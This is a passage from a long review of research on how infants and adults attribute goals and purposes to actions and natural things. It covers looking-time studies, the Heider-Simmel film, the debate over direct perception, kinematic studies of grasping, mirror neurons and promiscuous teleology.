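Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) offer a different explanation in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*. In Woodward's test the person always reaches for the same toy in the same place, so either the toy or the place could be the goal. Older infants may assume that people reach for a thing because of what it is, while three-month-olds may not. If so, three-month-olds should be able to work out the goal when the evidence rules out either the toy or the place.

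Woo and colleagues tested this with 117 three-month-olds in five experiments. They had the actor's touch change the toys' colour and ring a bell, because earlier research had suggested that infants this young need to see a reach have an effect. The table shows how long the infants looked in four of the experiments.

| What the actor had done before | Average look when he or she reached for a different object | Average look when he or she reached to a different place |
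| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached for one object in one place | 22.0 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| Reached for one object in two places | 13.2 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| Reached to one place for two objects | 7.3 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| The same, but then moved to a new seat, so that every path was new | 9.3 seconds | 15.0 seconds |

When the evidence was ambiguous, the infants had no preference. When the actor kept reaching for the same object wherever it was, they looked longer at a reach for a different object. When he kept reaching to the same place, they looked longer at a reach to a different place. In the fifth experiment, the actor's hand fell limply onto an object, and the infants did not treat the object as a goal, so the other results are hard to explain by infants simply noticing what the hand touched.

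Each experiment had only 20 to 24 infants, whose looking times varied widely. The pandemic also forced Woo and colleagues to run all but the first experiment by video call, with a new actor and setting. The difference between the first two experiments, which is central to their argument, barely reached statistical significance. Despite these weaknesses, the results make it less likely that infants must perform an action themselves before they can see its goal. One-year-olds watching a ball jump over a barrier are also seeing an action they can't perform.

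### Attempts that fail

When a person fails to reach a goal, the outcome doesn't show what the goal was. *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021), a student thesis from the Arctic University of Norway that reviews experiments on this subject, describes a study in which Amanda Brandone and Henry Wellman showed infants a person reaching over a barrier for a ball, then removed the barrier. If the person had got the ball before, infants of eight, 10 and 12 months all looked longer when the person kept reaching in an arc. If the person had tried and failed, only the 10- and 12-month-olds did so. Infants may therefore learn to recognise goals from successful actions slightly before they can recognise them from failed ones. However, a hand that misses a ball has still moved towards it, so an infant could expect a direct reach without understanding that the person had failed.

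In the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff's *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), 18-month-olds watched an adult handle five objects that the laboratory had made specially, including a dumbbell that could be pulled apart and a box with a button to press with a stick. Some children saw the adult succeed. Others saw him fail three times with each object. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, for example, and the stick came down beside the button. When given the objects, the children who had seen only failures completed the action the adult had attempted on 80 per cent of trials, compared with 76 per cent for those who had seen him succeed.

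Children who played with the objects without seeing a demonstration performed these actions on only 24 per cent of trials. Those who had watched the adult handle the objects without trying to do anything in particular performed them on 20 per cent. Nine of the ten children in that last group copied at least one of his pointless movements. Toddlers are willing to imitate what they see, so it is more striking that the children who watched failures so often did something they had never seen.

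Meltzoff then built a device with pincers that pulled at the dumbbell and slipped off, much as human fingers had. Sixty per cent of children pulled the dumbbell apart after watching a person fail, but only 10 per cent did so after watching the device. He concluded that children of this age understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that nine-month-olds seem to attribute goals to balls. Perhaps the toddlers understood what the device was doing but felt no urge to finish its task.

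Twelve-month-olds fail Meltzoff's test, although 10-month-olds passed Brandone and Wellman's. Csibra points out that a child who imitates a failed action must set aside the result she saw and replace it with one she only inferred. Children who can do this may also be able to help, and at about 18 months many will open the cabinet for the man with the books.

### How much a longer look can show

Most of this evidence comes from small groups of infants who looked a few seconds longer at one thing than another. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months to test whether the effect is real. Infants looked about two seconds, or 25 per cent, longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. The difference was 0.29 standard deviations, which is small but well above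 zero, and 62 of the 76 studies found a difference in the predicted direction.

Critics have long suspected that infants are only responding to how new a scene looks. Kunin and colleagues measured the effect of visual novelty in the same studies by comparing infants' responses to the last familiar event and the first event that was expected but looked new. The effect was 0.24 standard deviations, about as large as the effect of surprise. Infants who lost interest quickly in the repeated event looked longer at visually new events afterwards, but did not respond more strongly to unexpected ones. If visual novelty caused both effects, they should have varied together.

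The average may be too high, because studies that find nothing are less likely to appear in journals. One statistical test suggested that some imprecise studies with weak results were missing, but another showed no sign of bias. Corrected for possible bias, the effect was 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method.

These figures combine expectations about goals with expectations about physical objects, such as that things fall without support. Kunin and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two kinds of expectation. For the expectation that agents act efficiently, Wik's thesis reports a larger figure of 0.43, from 15 papers with 1,020 infants. In the control conditions, where the agent had not acted efficiently at first, the effect was close to zero, as the teleological account predicts. But Wik found evidence of publication bias, so 0.43 may be an overestimate.

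The two analyses reached different conclusions about age. Wik found signs of a developmental milestone late in the first year, which fits the failures of younger infants in several experiments. Kunin and colleagues found that the effect of surprise was smaller in older infants. The results may differ because the analyses pooled different mixtures of experiments, but the conflict makes any exact age for the start of goal attribution doubtful.

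McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, point out that a longer look might mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, so even a reliable difference in looking time can have several explanations. Well-chosen controls can rule out some of them. In one experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe, infants watched a toy rabbit pass behind a screen without appearing in a window. They looked longer when the rabbit was tall enough that it should have been visible there than when it was short. The difference disappeared if they had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, which gave them a way to explain the same event.

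### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character bumped the climber up the hill and another bumped it down. Given a choice between the two characters, 6- and 10-month-olds mostly reached for the helper. A large replication did not reproduce this well-known finding.

ManyBabies, an international group of laboratories that repeats infant experiments on a large scale, tested this in 37 laboratories on five continents. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) reports that the laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged about five to 10 months and included 567 in the analysis. Only 49.34 per cent chose the helper. In a comparison where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

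A later meta-analysis, *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, combined 181 results from 4,036 infants up to 32 months old, across many kinds of scene, and still estimated that 64 per cent preferred characters who helped, comforted or acted fairly. It found no evidence of publication bias, but larger studies reported smaller effects, so the true figure may well be lower. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, infants did favour helpers. The researchers suggest that the hill scene may produce a weaker effect than their own scene, in which a character helps with a ball, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach.

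ManyBabies measured which character infants preferred, not whether they understood what the climber was trying to do. To choose the helper because it helped, an infant must recognise the climber's goal, see that one character advances it, like characters who do that, and reach for the one she likes. A failure at any of these steps would produce the same result, so an infant who understood the scene perfectly could still show no preference because she didn't care who helped.

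The result, however, weakens one argument for early goal attribution. If infants reliably chose helpers, they would presumably have to recognise what the helpers were helping with. Hamlin (2015) made a version of this argument in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, reporting that the preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. Other researchers had suggested that infants simply liked whichever character they saw when the climber bounced. Because the ManyBabies data showed no overall preference, the hill scene gives little support to either explanation. The looking-time experiments on reaching and efficiency do not depend on the hill scene.

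### What infants have in mind

Psychologists who accept these results still disagree about what an infant is thinking. Gergely and colleagues originally said that 12-month-olds take Dennett's intentional stance towards the small ball. Critics replied that an infant could expect the ball to follow a certain path without attributing an intention to it. Gergely and Csibra accepted the point and proposed the teleological stance instead.

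In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) use an old joke to illustrate the difference between explaining an action by its goal and explaining it by a mental state. Why did the chicken cross the road? "To get to the other side" gives a goal, while "It wanted to be on the other side" gives a mental state. As long as the chicken sees the road as it is, both answers lead to the same predictions, because the goal corresponds to a desire and the physical constraint to a belief. An experiment in which the agent knows all the relevant facts therefore can't show which kind of explanation the infant is using.

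An agent's mental states matter when the observer knows about them from another source. For example, someone who sees a man open a bottle of wine, and knows that he dislikes wine, can infer that he is opening it for somebody else. Mental states also matter when the agent is mistaken. Children as old as three and a half often fail to take into account that another person doesn't know something they know, although one nonverbal experiment suggested that 15-month-olds can do so.

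Csibra offers some evidence that goal attribution can work without a theory of mind. People with autism often have great difficulty attributing mental states to others, but in several studies they attributed goals to animated shapes much as other people do. This evidence can't show that typical one-year-olds attribute goals without a theory of mind. The blanket experiment fits both explanations equally well. Infants may have judged that using the forehead was efficient for someone with busy hands, or they may have understood that the woman chose to do it.

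A third possibility is that infants have learned how familiar things move and have no general idea of a goal. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (Király, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2003) describes a related "narrow scope" view, that six- and nine-month-olds see goals only in very familiar actions such as grasping. In one study that fits this, six-month-olds attributed goals to a person and a humanlike robot but not to a moving box. But in a follow-up, infants of the same age did attribute a goal to the box when it sometimes went round an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. Experience with people may help, but infants can apparently also recognise a goal when an unfamiliar object reaches the same place by different routes.

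Learning could still explain a great deal. An infant might learn that things go straight unless something is in the way. But to explain all the results, that lesson would have to cover balls, hands and boxes and allow infants to infer an obstacle they cannot see. It would then be very close to the efficiency principle, and the dispute would be mainly about where the principle comes from. The experiments don't show that it is innate. An efficiency rule that doesn't refer to mental states seems the simplest explanation of what one-year-olds do, and it is precise enough that computer scientists have built formal models on it.

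Adults who watched Gergely and colleagues' cartoon of moving balls described it in mental terms, much as adults had described the moving shapes in a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. The small ball easily seems to hesitate at the barrier while the large one encourages it to jump. These descriptions don't show that adults need to attribute mental states to the balls to find the goal, because they may identify it from the ball's path and attribute the hesitation afterwards.

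The man at the cabinet is harder to explain with a rule of efficiency. Walking into closed doors is a very poor way to put books away, so an observer who considered only his movements and the doors might conclude, like the infants who saw a pointless jump, that he had no goal she could predict. She can make sense of his actions by supposing that he thinks the doors are open, but that requires her to consider what he believes.

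## Whether purpose is seen or inferred

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether people literally see goals, or see only movements and infer the goals so quickly that they don't notice. Deciding that the man at the cabinet must think the doors are open seems to require reasoning about him, but most people watching him would probably say they just saw what he was trying to do. They may be right about the experience without knowing how they reached the judgement.

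### A fight between triangles

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film about two and a half minutes long. They cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard and photographed them on a lit glass plate, moving them slightly between exposures. The only other object in the film is a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door.

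They showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, though two saw birds. In a typical account, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, the men fight and she hides in a room. The exception wrote about triangles entering and leaving a rectangle, but she ended up calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 reported that the triangles fight, that the large one gets shut in and tries to get out, and that it chases the other two shapes.

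Viewers agreed less about the reasons for these actions. Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and then questioned them. Thirty-three said that the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. When asked why the triangles fought, half said that two men were fighting over a woman, and 11 said that the large triangle was a bully. One thought a mother was punishing her children for coming home late. As with Anscombe's man at the pump, each action had a chain of possible goals, and the viewers largely agreed about the nearest ones but made up the more distant ones.

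A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, a man struggles with Evil and Fate, and in another, an executioner visits a prisoner. What people think the shapes are doing evidently depends on how the shapes move. That would be true whether viewers saw the goals or inferred them, because the inference would start from the same movements. The experiment can't show which they did, and Heider and Simmel did not mean it to. They used the word "perception" for any cognitive response to what reaches the senses.

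### Telling perception from quick judgement

Meyer and Baggs (2025), in *Why Direct Social Perception Theory Needs To Be More Gibsonian*, cite criteria from the psychologists Brian Scholl and Tao Gao for calling a process perceptual: it is fairly automatic and hard to resist, people can't observe its workings by introspection, and specific, subtle features of what they see strongly control it. The last criterion is the most informative, because a well-practised judgement can meet the other two. A fluent reader can't help understanding the word "exit" and can't observe how she does it, but changing the typeface doesn't change what she understands.

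The impression that one thing has caused another to move does well by this standard, because the effect is specific to a particular part of the retina and no known process of judgement is. Scholl and Gao doubt that the impression that something is alive could pass the same test, because that impression depends on a pattern of movement spread over space and time.

Chasing is a better test case for purpose, because a chaser has a goal. Spaulding's *On Direct Social Perception* cites experiments by Scholl in which people could not help seeing certain movements as chasing or following, even in very sparse displays. The viewers were probably not just choosing a colourful way to describe moving dots, but they could still have inferred the chasing automatically.

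Other experiments have measured what viewers do instead of what they report. Meyer and Baggs describe a study by Jay Pratt and colleagues in which four shapes moved about a screen, sometimes colliding. One shape then changed direction without hitting anything, as if it had moved itself. When a shape later changed, people noticed sooner if it was the one that had seemed to move itself. The effect was stronger when that shape had turned more sharply or moved faster, so fine visual detail made a difference. This is evidence that apparent self-movement attracts attention, but it doesn't show that viewers saw a purpose, because a shape can seem to move itself without seeming to want anything.

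### The argument for direct perception

The two older theories of how people understand one another assume that mental states are hidden. According to theory-theory, an observer infers a mental state from behaviour using something like a scientific theory of how minds work. According to simulation theory, she uses her own mind as a model of the other person's. The philosophers Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi reject the shared assumption that mental states are hidden.

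Zahavi's *Empathy and direct social perception* starts from the claim that actions and expressions have psychological meaning in themselves. When a mother embraces her child, an observer sees a meaningful act, rather than seeing her arms move and then looking for a mental state to explain the movement. Some philosophers who share this view go further and say that the visible expression is literally part of the emotion.

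The next premise is that people can perceive this meaning. Gallagher says that when he looks at his car, he sees his car, rather than seeing redness and a shape and then putting them together. If his perception is rich enough for that, he may also be able to see that someone is angry or is reaching for a cup.

For Zahavi, an observer understands another person's state directly if she is aware of it without having to attend to something else first, and if she experiences it as present. Seeing someone writhe in pain is direct, while finding painkillers and an empty glass by his bed and concluding that he has been in pain is indirect. If all these premises are true, people can sometimes see what others feel or intend without any further step.

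Zahavi accepts that some mental states are not visible and that observers make mistakes. He is largely interested in how people know that others have minds at all, which he thinks they hardly ever doubt. He could be right about that even if people usually had to infer which goal someone was pursuing.

### Behaviourism and context

The philosopher Pierre Jacob objects that the view leads to behaviourism, which roughly identifies mental states with behaviour. He argues that someone who sees a man's movements sees his intention only if the movements are the intention. But then there would be nothing more to the intention than how the man moves, which Jacob thinks is plainly false. He adds that people often need to know the context. For instance, it can be hard to tell an expression of disgust from one of pain without knowing what caused it.

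Zahavi answers that a mind is more than its expression, but that the expression can still have psychological content. Stoics hide their pain and actors pretend to feel it, but he regards these as exceptions. His reply avoids behaviourism if seeing part of something can count as seeing the thing, as it does when someone sees a mug from the front. It works less well for intentions, because different intentions can produce the same visible behaviour. In Anscombe's example, a man pumping water moves his arm in the same way whether he intends to poison the household or is just doing his job.

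On context, Zahavi points out that people need background knowledge to see ordinary objects too. A trocar is a pointed surgical instrument used with a tube to enter a vein or body cavity. Only someone who has learned about trocars can see one as a trocar, but it would be odd to say that a surgeon doesn't really see it. This seems right as a description of the surgeon's experience. It also shows that a judgement can be "direct" in Zahavi's sense and still depend on years of training.

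### What counts as an inference

Spaulding argues that the two sides are talking past each other because they rarely say what an inference is. She lists five meanings, from loosest to strictest:

1. any computation carried out below the level of the person
2. psychological processing that follows Bayesian principles of statistics, as in some computer models of goal recognition
3. psychological processing that uses information from beyond the senses
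4. psychological processing that goes from premises to a conclusion
5. conscious, deliberate reasoning from explicit premises.

Spaulding's list of senses of "inference" creates a dilemma for the direct-perception view, which holds that people see goals without inferring them. The view is false in the loosest sense of the word, because even seeing a coffee cup takes a great deal of computation. It is often true in the strictest sense, but most of its opponents would agree with it, since they think the inferences are automatic and unconscious. Spaulding concludes that the debate has reached an impasse.

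She therefore suggests asking which beliefs about other minds come directly from a perceptual system. Following the philosopher Jack Lyons, she requires that the system start from the sense organs, that the person not control its inputs directly, and that none of those inputs be conscious beliefs. She thinks beliefs about what a hand is doing, such as grabbing or pushing, can meet these conditions, but beliefs about the purpose of the action cannot. An observer may see that someone is grabbing a piece of cake, but needs beliefs about the situation to tell whether he means to eat it, serve it or move it out of the way. Observers can also deliberate about those beliefs and change their minds.

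This distinction is helpful, but being able to reconsider a judgement does not show that it began as an inference. A person who sees a cup on the desk can also wonder whether it is a fake. Spaulding admits that chasing is hard to place, because it involves a goal beyond the movement, yet people can't help seeing it. She is inclined to classify it with grabbing and pushing.

A reviewer of Spaulding's paper raised a more troubling case. He knew about racial prejudice and rejected it, but he could not help seeing a Black teenager on a bus as intending to mug him. Spaulding replies that the association with danger may be automatic, but that he can still consciously correct his belief about the boy's intention. On either account, a judgement that feels like direct perception can come from prejudice.

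Lo Presti (2020), in *Leave inference alone*, argues that the two sides need not disagree. His example is a physicist looking into a cloud chamber, where passing particles leave trails of vapour. She sees a hooked trail and judges, without any intermediate step, that a muon, a kind of subatomic particle, is present. Her judgement is still inferential in Lo Presti's sense, because the concept of a muon applies only on the evidence of such trails, and because she counts as knowing that a muon is there only if she could justify saying so. Similarly, someone may see at once that a friend is sad and be able to give a reason if asked.

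Lo Presti shows that "direct" and "inferential" are not always opposites. But he is concerned with what entitles a person to a judgement, not with how her brain produces it. A defender of the older theories could also say that the physicist sees a trail, not a muon, and that people likewise see behaviour, not intentions. To account for capacities that develop before speech, Lo Presti allows that a child may justify a judgement by what she does next, such as by trying to comfort someone who looks sad. This makes the ability to justify a judgement much easier to have, but it also makes it harder to say who lacks that ability.

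### Looking for the information

Gibson, who introduced the idea of affordances, thought that perception picks up structure already present in the light reaching the eye. Meyer and Baggs want to extend this idea to how we perceive people. They argue that if observers can see what someone intends, some pattern in that person's movements must reveal it, and that researchers should look for that pattern instead of arguing about the word "direct".

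Their best example is a study by Paul Morris and David Lewis of footballers who pretend that an opponent has knocked them over. People who watched videos of real and faked falls largely agreed about which were fake, and they were mostly right. The visible clues included a delay between the tackle and the fall, rolling that the tackle couldn't have caused, and a player who was hit in the chest but clutched his face. So a deceptive intention can leave visible traces. But a viewer could also have inferred the deception from these clues and what she knows about collisions, especially when the player clutched the wrong part of his body.

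Meyer and Baggs concede that most of the work of identifying such patterns remains to be done. If nobody has found the perceptual basis for detecting some social property, they write, "we must assume that we have not looked hard enough". That may be a good rule for deciding what to study next, but under this rule no failed search could count against the theory. The theory is easier to test on a simple action for which researchers can measure every movement.

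### Grasping a bottle to drink or to pour

In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (2016), Cavallo, Koul and colleagues recorded 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. Cameras tracked reflective markers on their hands to measure details such as the height of the wrist and the gap between finger and thumb. The two kinds of grasp differed before the hand touched the bottle. A statistical classifier that used 16 such measurements identified the intention behind 92.3 per cent of the movements.

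The information was therefore there, though perhaps less plainly than this figure suggests. In a related study, *Doing It Your Way*, Koul, Cavallo and colleagues (2016) found that people have personal styles of grasping. A program that sorted 461 grasps by similarity of movement, with no information about who had made them, grouped all but four with the same person's other grasps made with the same intention. Cavallo and colleagues probably trained their classifier on other grasps by the same people they tested it on, an advantage that someone watching a stranger doesn't have.

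Cavallo and colleagues then showed people video clips that stopped when the fingers reached the bottle. The first group saw the 100 clips with the movements most typical of each intention and did slightly better than chance, scoring 0.61 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second group saw all 256 clips from one half of the recordings and was right 51.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

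The researchers used the first group's answers to build a model of which movements people would find easy to read. The height of the wrist late in the reach was especially important, and people tended to say "pour" when it was low. The researchers then took the 100 clips from the other half of the recordings that the model predicted people would get right most often, and showed them to a third group. This group was correct 67.7 per cent of the time, close to the model's prediction. People can evidently use small differences in movement, but many ordinary grasps don't show the differences they rely on.

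The highest scores, about 74 per cent, come from *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* (Koul, Cavallo and colleagues, 2018), but they don't measure how often people can read a stranger's intention from one reach. The study used the same model to choose 90 clips that should be easy to read, and participants saw five clips of the same intention before giving each answer. If they had judged each clip independently and gone with the majority, they could have reached 74 per cent by being right about 63 per cent of the time on single clips.

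Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, used something closer to a scene at a dinner table. Four actors reached for various cups, either to drink from them or to move them. Viewers could see the table and the actor's upper body, but a hat hid the actor's eyes so that gaze wouldn't reveal the intention. In the first experiment, with 30 people, the median score was 50.8 per cent. In a larger, preregistered experiment, the average was 46.9 per cent.

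| Experiment | Clips | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cavallo and colleagues, second group | All 256 from half the recordings | 51.9% |
| Cavallo and colleagues, third group | 100 that a model picked as easy to read | 67.7% |
| Koul and colleagues, 2018 | 90 that the model picked, with one answer after five clips | 74% for drinking, 73% for pouring |
| Rutkowska and colleagues, larger experiment | 64 natural scenes, not picked for readability | 46.9% |

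These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In these studies, people did better than chance only when researchers had selected the clips for being typical or easy to read. It may also have mattered that Rutkowska and colleagues showed each clip only once, and that their actors were drinking or moving a cup rather than drinking or pouring. They did not measure the movements, so their clips may have contained too little information for anyone to use. The average score of 46.9 per cent was about three standard errors below chance, so something in the scenes may even have misled people.

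People also differ in how they grasp objects. Koul and colleagues' 2016 study found that some ways of grasping were consistently harder to read than others, so an experiment's result may depend partly on whom the researchers filmed. In everyday life, people rarely have to rely on the grasp. For example, an empty glass beside the bottle is a good clue that someone is about to pour.

### Mirror neurons

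Mirror neurons are nerve cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Some researchers think they explain how people read intentions. In the inferior parietal lobule, certain cells fire more strongly when an animal grasps food to eat it than when it grasps food to put it in a box. Most of these cells show the same preference when the animal is only watching. According to the action-chain account, each cell belongs to a chain that prepares a whole sequence, such as grasping food and bringing it to the mouth. When seeing a grasp sets off a chain in an observer's brain, the observer anticipates what comes next.

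The obvious objection is that one movement can belong to many chains. A man who raises his hand in the street may be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp. A man in a white coat who holds a scalpel to someone's chest may be a surgeon or a murderer. Something has to select the right chain. If the surroundings do, the brain does much of the work of identifying the intention before the mirror neurons fire, perhaps in other regions.

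Cavallo and colleagues suggest that the surroundings first narrow down the possibilities and small differences in movement then select the chain. This requires observers to notice those differences, but viewers shown the full range of grasps could not tell them apart. The mechanism also could not easily explain why people see a fight between triangles, which have no hands and do not move like people.

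Brain scans offer some support. In a 2018 experiment, Koul and colleagues trained a program to tell from people's brain activity whether they were watching someone grasp an object in order to drink or to pour. It was right 78 per cent of the time using the inferior parietal lobule, and 68 per cent using part of the frontal lobe that researchers also associate with mirror neurons. But it was also right 78 per cent of the time using a visual area at the back of the brain. The two kinds of clip looked different, so a region could respond differently to them without representing anyone's intention. The scans also can't show that people need these regions to recognise someone's intention.

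If observers imitate actions internally, the muscle that opens their mouths might activate slightly when they watch someone reach for a drink. Rutkowska and colleagues found no sign of this, but they also found no clear response when people watched the drinking itself, so their measurements may not have been sensitive enough. It remains plausible that mirror neurons help observers recognise that a hand is grasping a bottle, though the evidence that they help observers predict what the person will do with it is much weaker.

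### Speed, immediacy and accuracy

These experiments best support "intuitive" in the sense of "without conscious steps". The 33 women who wrote about fights and chases had not been told to look for them, and people apparently can't help seeing some movements as chasing. The absence of conscious steps fits Zahavi's description of how other people appear to us, but it fits unconscious inference equally well, because nobody would be aware of the inference.

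There is less evidence about speed. The women saw the film twice and could take as long as they liked to write about it. In Koul and colleagues' 2018 study, each clip lasted about a second, but participants watched five before answering and then had five seconds to respond. Seeing goals in a short clip shows that a person needs little to look at, but she may still take time to reach her judgement.

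The case for accuracy is the weakest. Heider and Simmel deliberately did not ask whether their viewers were right, and it is hard to say what a right answer about a cardboard triangle would be. Morris and Lewis's viewers were mostly right about faked falls, but those videos contained strong clues. People asked why a stranger was reaching for a bottle or a cup did little better than chance, unless researchers had first selected the most typical or easiest-to-read grasps.

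## Where human purpose attribution goes wrong

People can mistake the goal of an action, such as a stranger's reach for a bottle. They also make two larger mistakes, which are finding purposes in rocks and rivers, which nobody made and which have no goals, and missing the purposes of customs and techniques that other people follow for good reasons.

### Why rocks are pointed

Deborah Kelemen asked preschool children and adults what various things were for, and told them they could answer that a thing wasn't for anything. Adults gave purposes mainly to artefacts and parts of animals, but the children gave them to almost everything. They said, for example, that mountain peaks were "to climb" and lions were "for walking". Kelemen calls this tendency promiscuous teleology.

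Young children might take "What is it for?" to mean "What can it do?", so Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, asked a different question. She showed pictures of prehistoric animals, and of natural objects found near them, to 16 university students and 48 children aged about seven, eight and 10. She asked, for instance, why the rocks were so pointed, and offered two answers. One was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. The other gave a purpose. Half the participants were told that the points stopped animals from sitting on the rocks and smashing them, and the other half that they let itchy animals scratch themselves.

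Kelemen worried that the children might have treated this as a storytelling game. In a second experiment with new participants, she first explained how clouds form when water evaporates, rises and cools, and asked everyone to think like a scientist. The table shows how often each group chose a purpose for the rocks, ponds, sand and stones.

| Age group | Chose a purpose, no lesson | Chose a purpose after the lesson on clouds |
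| --- | --- | --- |
| About 7 | 71% | 68% |
| About 8 | 75% | 72% |
| About 10 | 57% | 44% |
| Adults | 11% | 11% |

The lesson made no statistically reliable difference, although the 10-year-olds who heard it no longer favoured explanations based on purpose. Without the lesson, seven-year-olds clearly preferred such explanations only when a feature protected the object itself, while 10-year-olds preferred them when the feature helped animals. Kelemen suggests the older children may have picked up popular ideas about ecology.

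Each age group had only 16 children, and the answers they had to choose from were poor. De Smedt and De Cruz (2020), in *Is intuitive teleological reasoning promiscuous?*, point out that the physical explanation was also wrong, because rocks don't become pointed when bits of stuff pile up, so children who rejected it weren't rejecting good geology. De Smedt and De Cruz also describe an experiment in which Marissa Greif and colleagues let preschoolers ask their own questions about unfamiliar animals and gadgets. The children asked what people used the gadgets for, but they asked what the animals ate and where they lived. Children evidently don't look for a purpose in everything they meet. But the preschoolers who said that mountain peaks were for climbing thought of that answer themselves, so the poor choice of answers can't fully explain why children see purposes in nature.

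### Adults in a hurry

Adults with time to think usually reject unwarranted purpose explanations, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. In *The Human Function Compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) asked undergraduates to judge explanations as good or bad at one of three speeds. Those who had to answer quickly accepted more unwarranted purpose explanations. They were no more likely to accept false physical explanations, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes, so time pressure had not simply made them careless.

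Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested physical scientists at leading American universities in the same way. The scientists accepted fewer unwarranted purposes than undergraduates or members of the public, but they too accepted more under time pressure. They did no better than humanities scholars, so long education seems to reduce the tendency, while a career in science doesn't seem to reduce it further.

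De Smedt and De Cruz describe a related study in which people looked at photographs and said whether "some being" had purposefully made the thing they saw. Finnish atheists said yes to natural things such as mountains 1 per cent of the time when they could take as long as they liked, but 23 per cent when they had to answer fast. For religious Finns, the figures were 25 and 41 per cent. The effect is large, though the hurried atheists still usually said no.

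These experiments don't all measure the same thing. The sentence about the sun includes the true claim that warmth nurtures life, and a hurried reader may agree with that claim without noticing that "because" presents it as an explanation. The frozen floodwater example contains nothing that could mislead a reader in this way. The photographs avoid this problem, but they test whether people see a maker in nature, which is not quite the same as seeing a purpose.

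### What people think humans are for

Lewry, Kelemen and Lombrozo (2023), in *The Moral Consequences of Teleological Beliefs About the Human Species*, asked whether people believe that humanity exists for a purpose. Of the 188 American adults they recruited online, 101 judged 25 statements, such as "Humans exist to procreate and perpetuate the species", as true or false. On average, they accepted 43 per cent of the statements, though the share of people who believe in a human purpose could be higher or lower. They accepted statements about reproduction most often, and statements about caring for the environment or improving society least often.

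The other 87 people read plain descriptions, such as that humans procreate, and accepted 86 per cent of them. Everyone also judged whether failing to do each thing was immoral or neutral. People who accepted more statements about human purpose were more likely to call these failures immoral, although this accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation. Accepting the plain descriptions did not predict moral judgements.

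Lewry and colleagues invented alien species to test whether beliefs about purpose cause moral judgments or the reverse. Participants who were told that a species existed to do something condemned members that didn't do it. Learning what was immoral for a species also changed what participants thought it existed to do. A further experiment suggested that people assume fulfilling a species' purpose is good for the species, and blame members who don't contribute. If so, mistaken beliefs about purpose can harm people, such as those who can't or don't want to have children.

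### Default, designer or "for"

One explanation is that people think of a purpose by default and must suppress it when they know better, which is harder when they are in a hurry. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) note that people who reflect less also accept more purpose explanations, perhaps because such explanations take less effort. People with Alzheimer's disease often say that rain exists so that plants and animals have water, while healthy people of the same age tend to say that it rains because water condenses into droplets. The disease may have cut off their access to what they once learned about how rain forms.

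Kelemen suggests that explaining things by their purpose becomes a default through early experience with artefacts. A baby lives among spoons, nappies and other things that are there because people use them. Later, when a child doesn't know why something exists, she may explain it as she would explain a spoon. She might do this only when asked for an explanation, and otherwise think of rocks in purely physical terms.

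A second explanation is that people assume a designer or some other agent behind nature. Kelemen considers the possibility that children see a river too dirty to drink from as broken in the same way as a fridge that no longer cools. Margaret Evans found that American children aged six to eight tended to say that God had made natural things, whether their families were Christian fundamentalists or not religious. According to *Religion and Morality*, children from non-fundamentalist communities abandon this view only as they get older. Adults who believe in Gaia, the idea that the Earth is a purposeful agent, also accept more purposes in nature, even if they are scientists.

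The link with religion is less consistent than this suggests. De Smedt and De Cruz report that some studies find more purpose explanations among believers in God and others do not. They think people spontaneously see purpose in nature but don't spontaneously infer a designer. *Reasons Things Happen for a Reason* similarly separates explanations that refer to an agent's intentions from those that refer only to design, and argues that people often use purpose explanations rationally and thoughtfully.

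A third possibility is that people mean something weaker by "for". The Nyishi of northern India say that hollows in trees are for hornbills to nest in. The psychologist bethany ojalehto and her colleagues interpret such statements as descriptions of how living things relate to one another. A speaker who means only that hornbills need the hollows is right.

The weaker meaning could explain some of the answers that Rose and Nichols (2020) report in *Teleological Essentialism*. They asked 40 adults for the "true purpose" of several things. For coal, 73 per cent said producing energy, and for vultures, 78 per cent said eating dead animals. But the question presupposes that vultures have a purpose, and "eating dead animals" may just be a description of what they do.

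Rose and Nichols then told 400 people about scientists who altered a vulture to look like a hummingbird. People tended to call it a vulture if it still ate dead animals and a hummingbird if it now only pollinated flowers. They classified a hot plate altered to look like a clock in much the same way. Rose and Nichols conclude that people think a kind of thing is defined by its purpose. In these stories, though, an animal's purpose changed only when its behaviour did, so people may have been classifying it by its behaviour.

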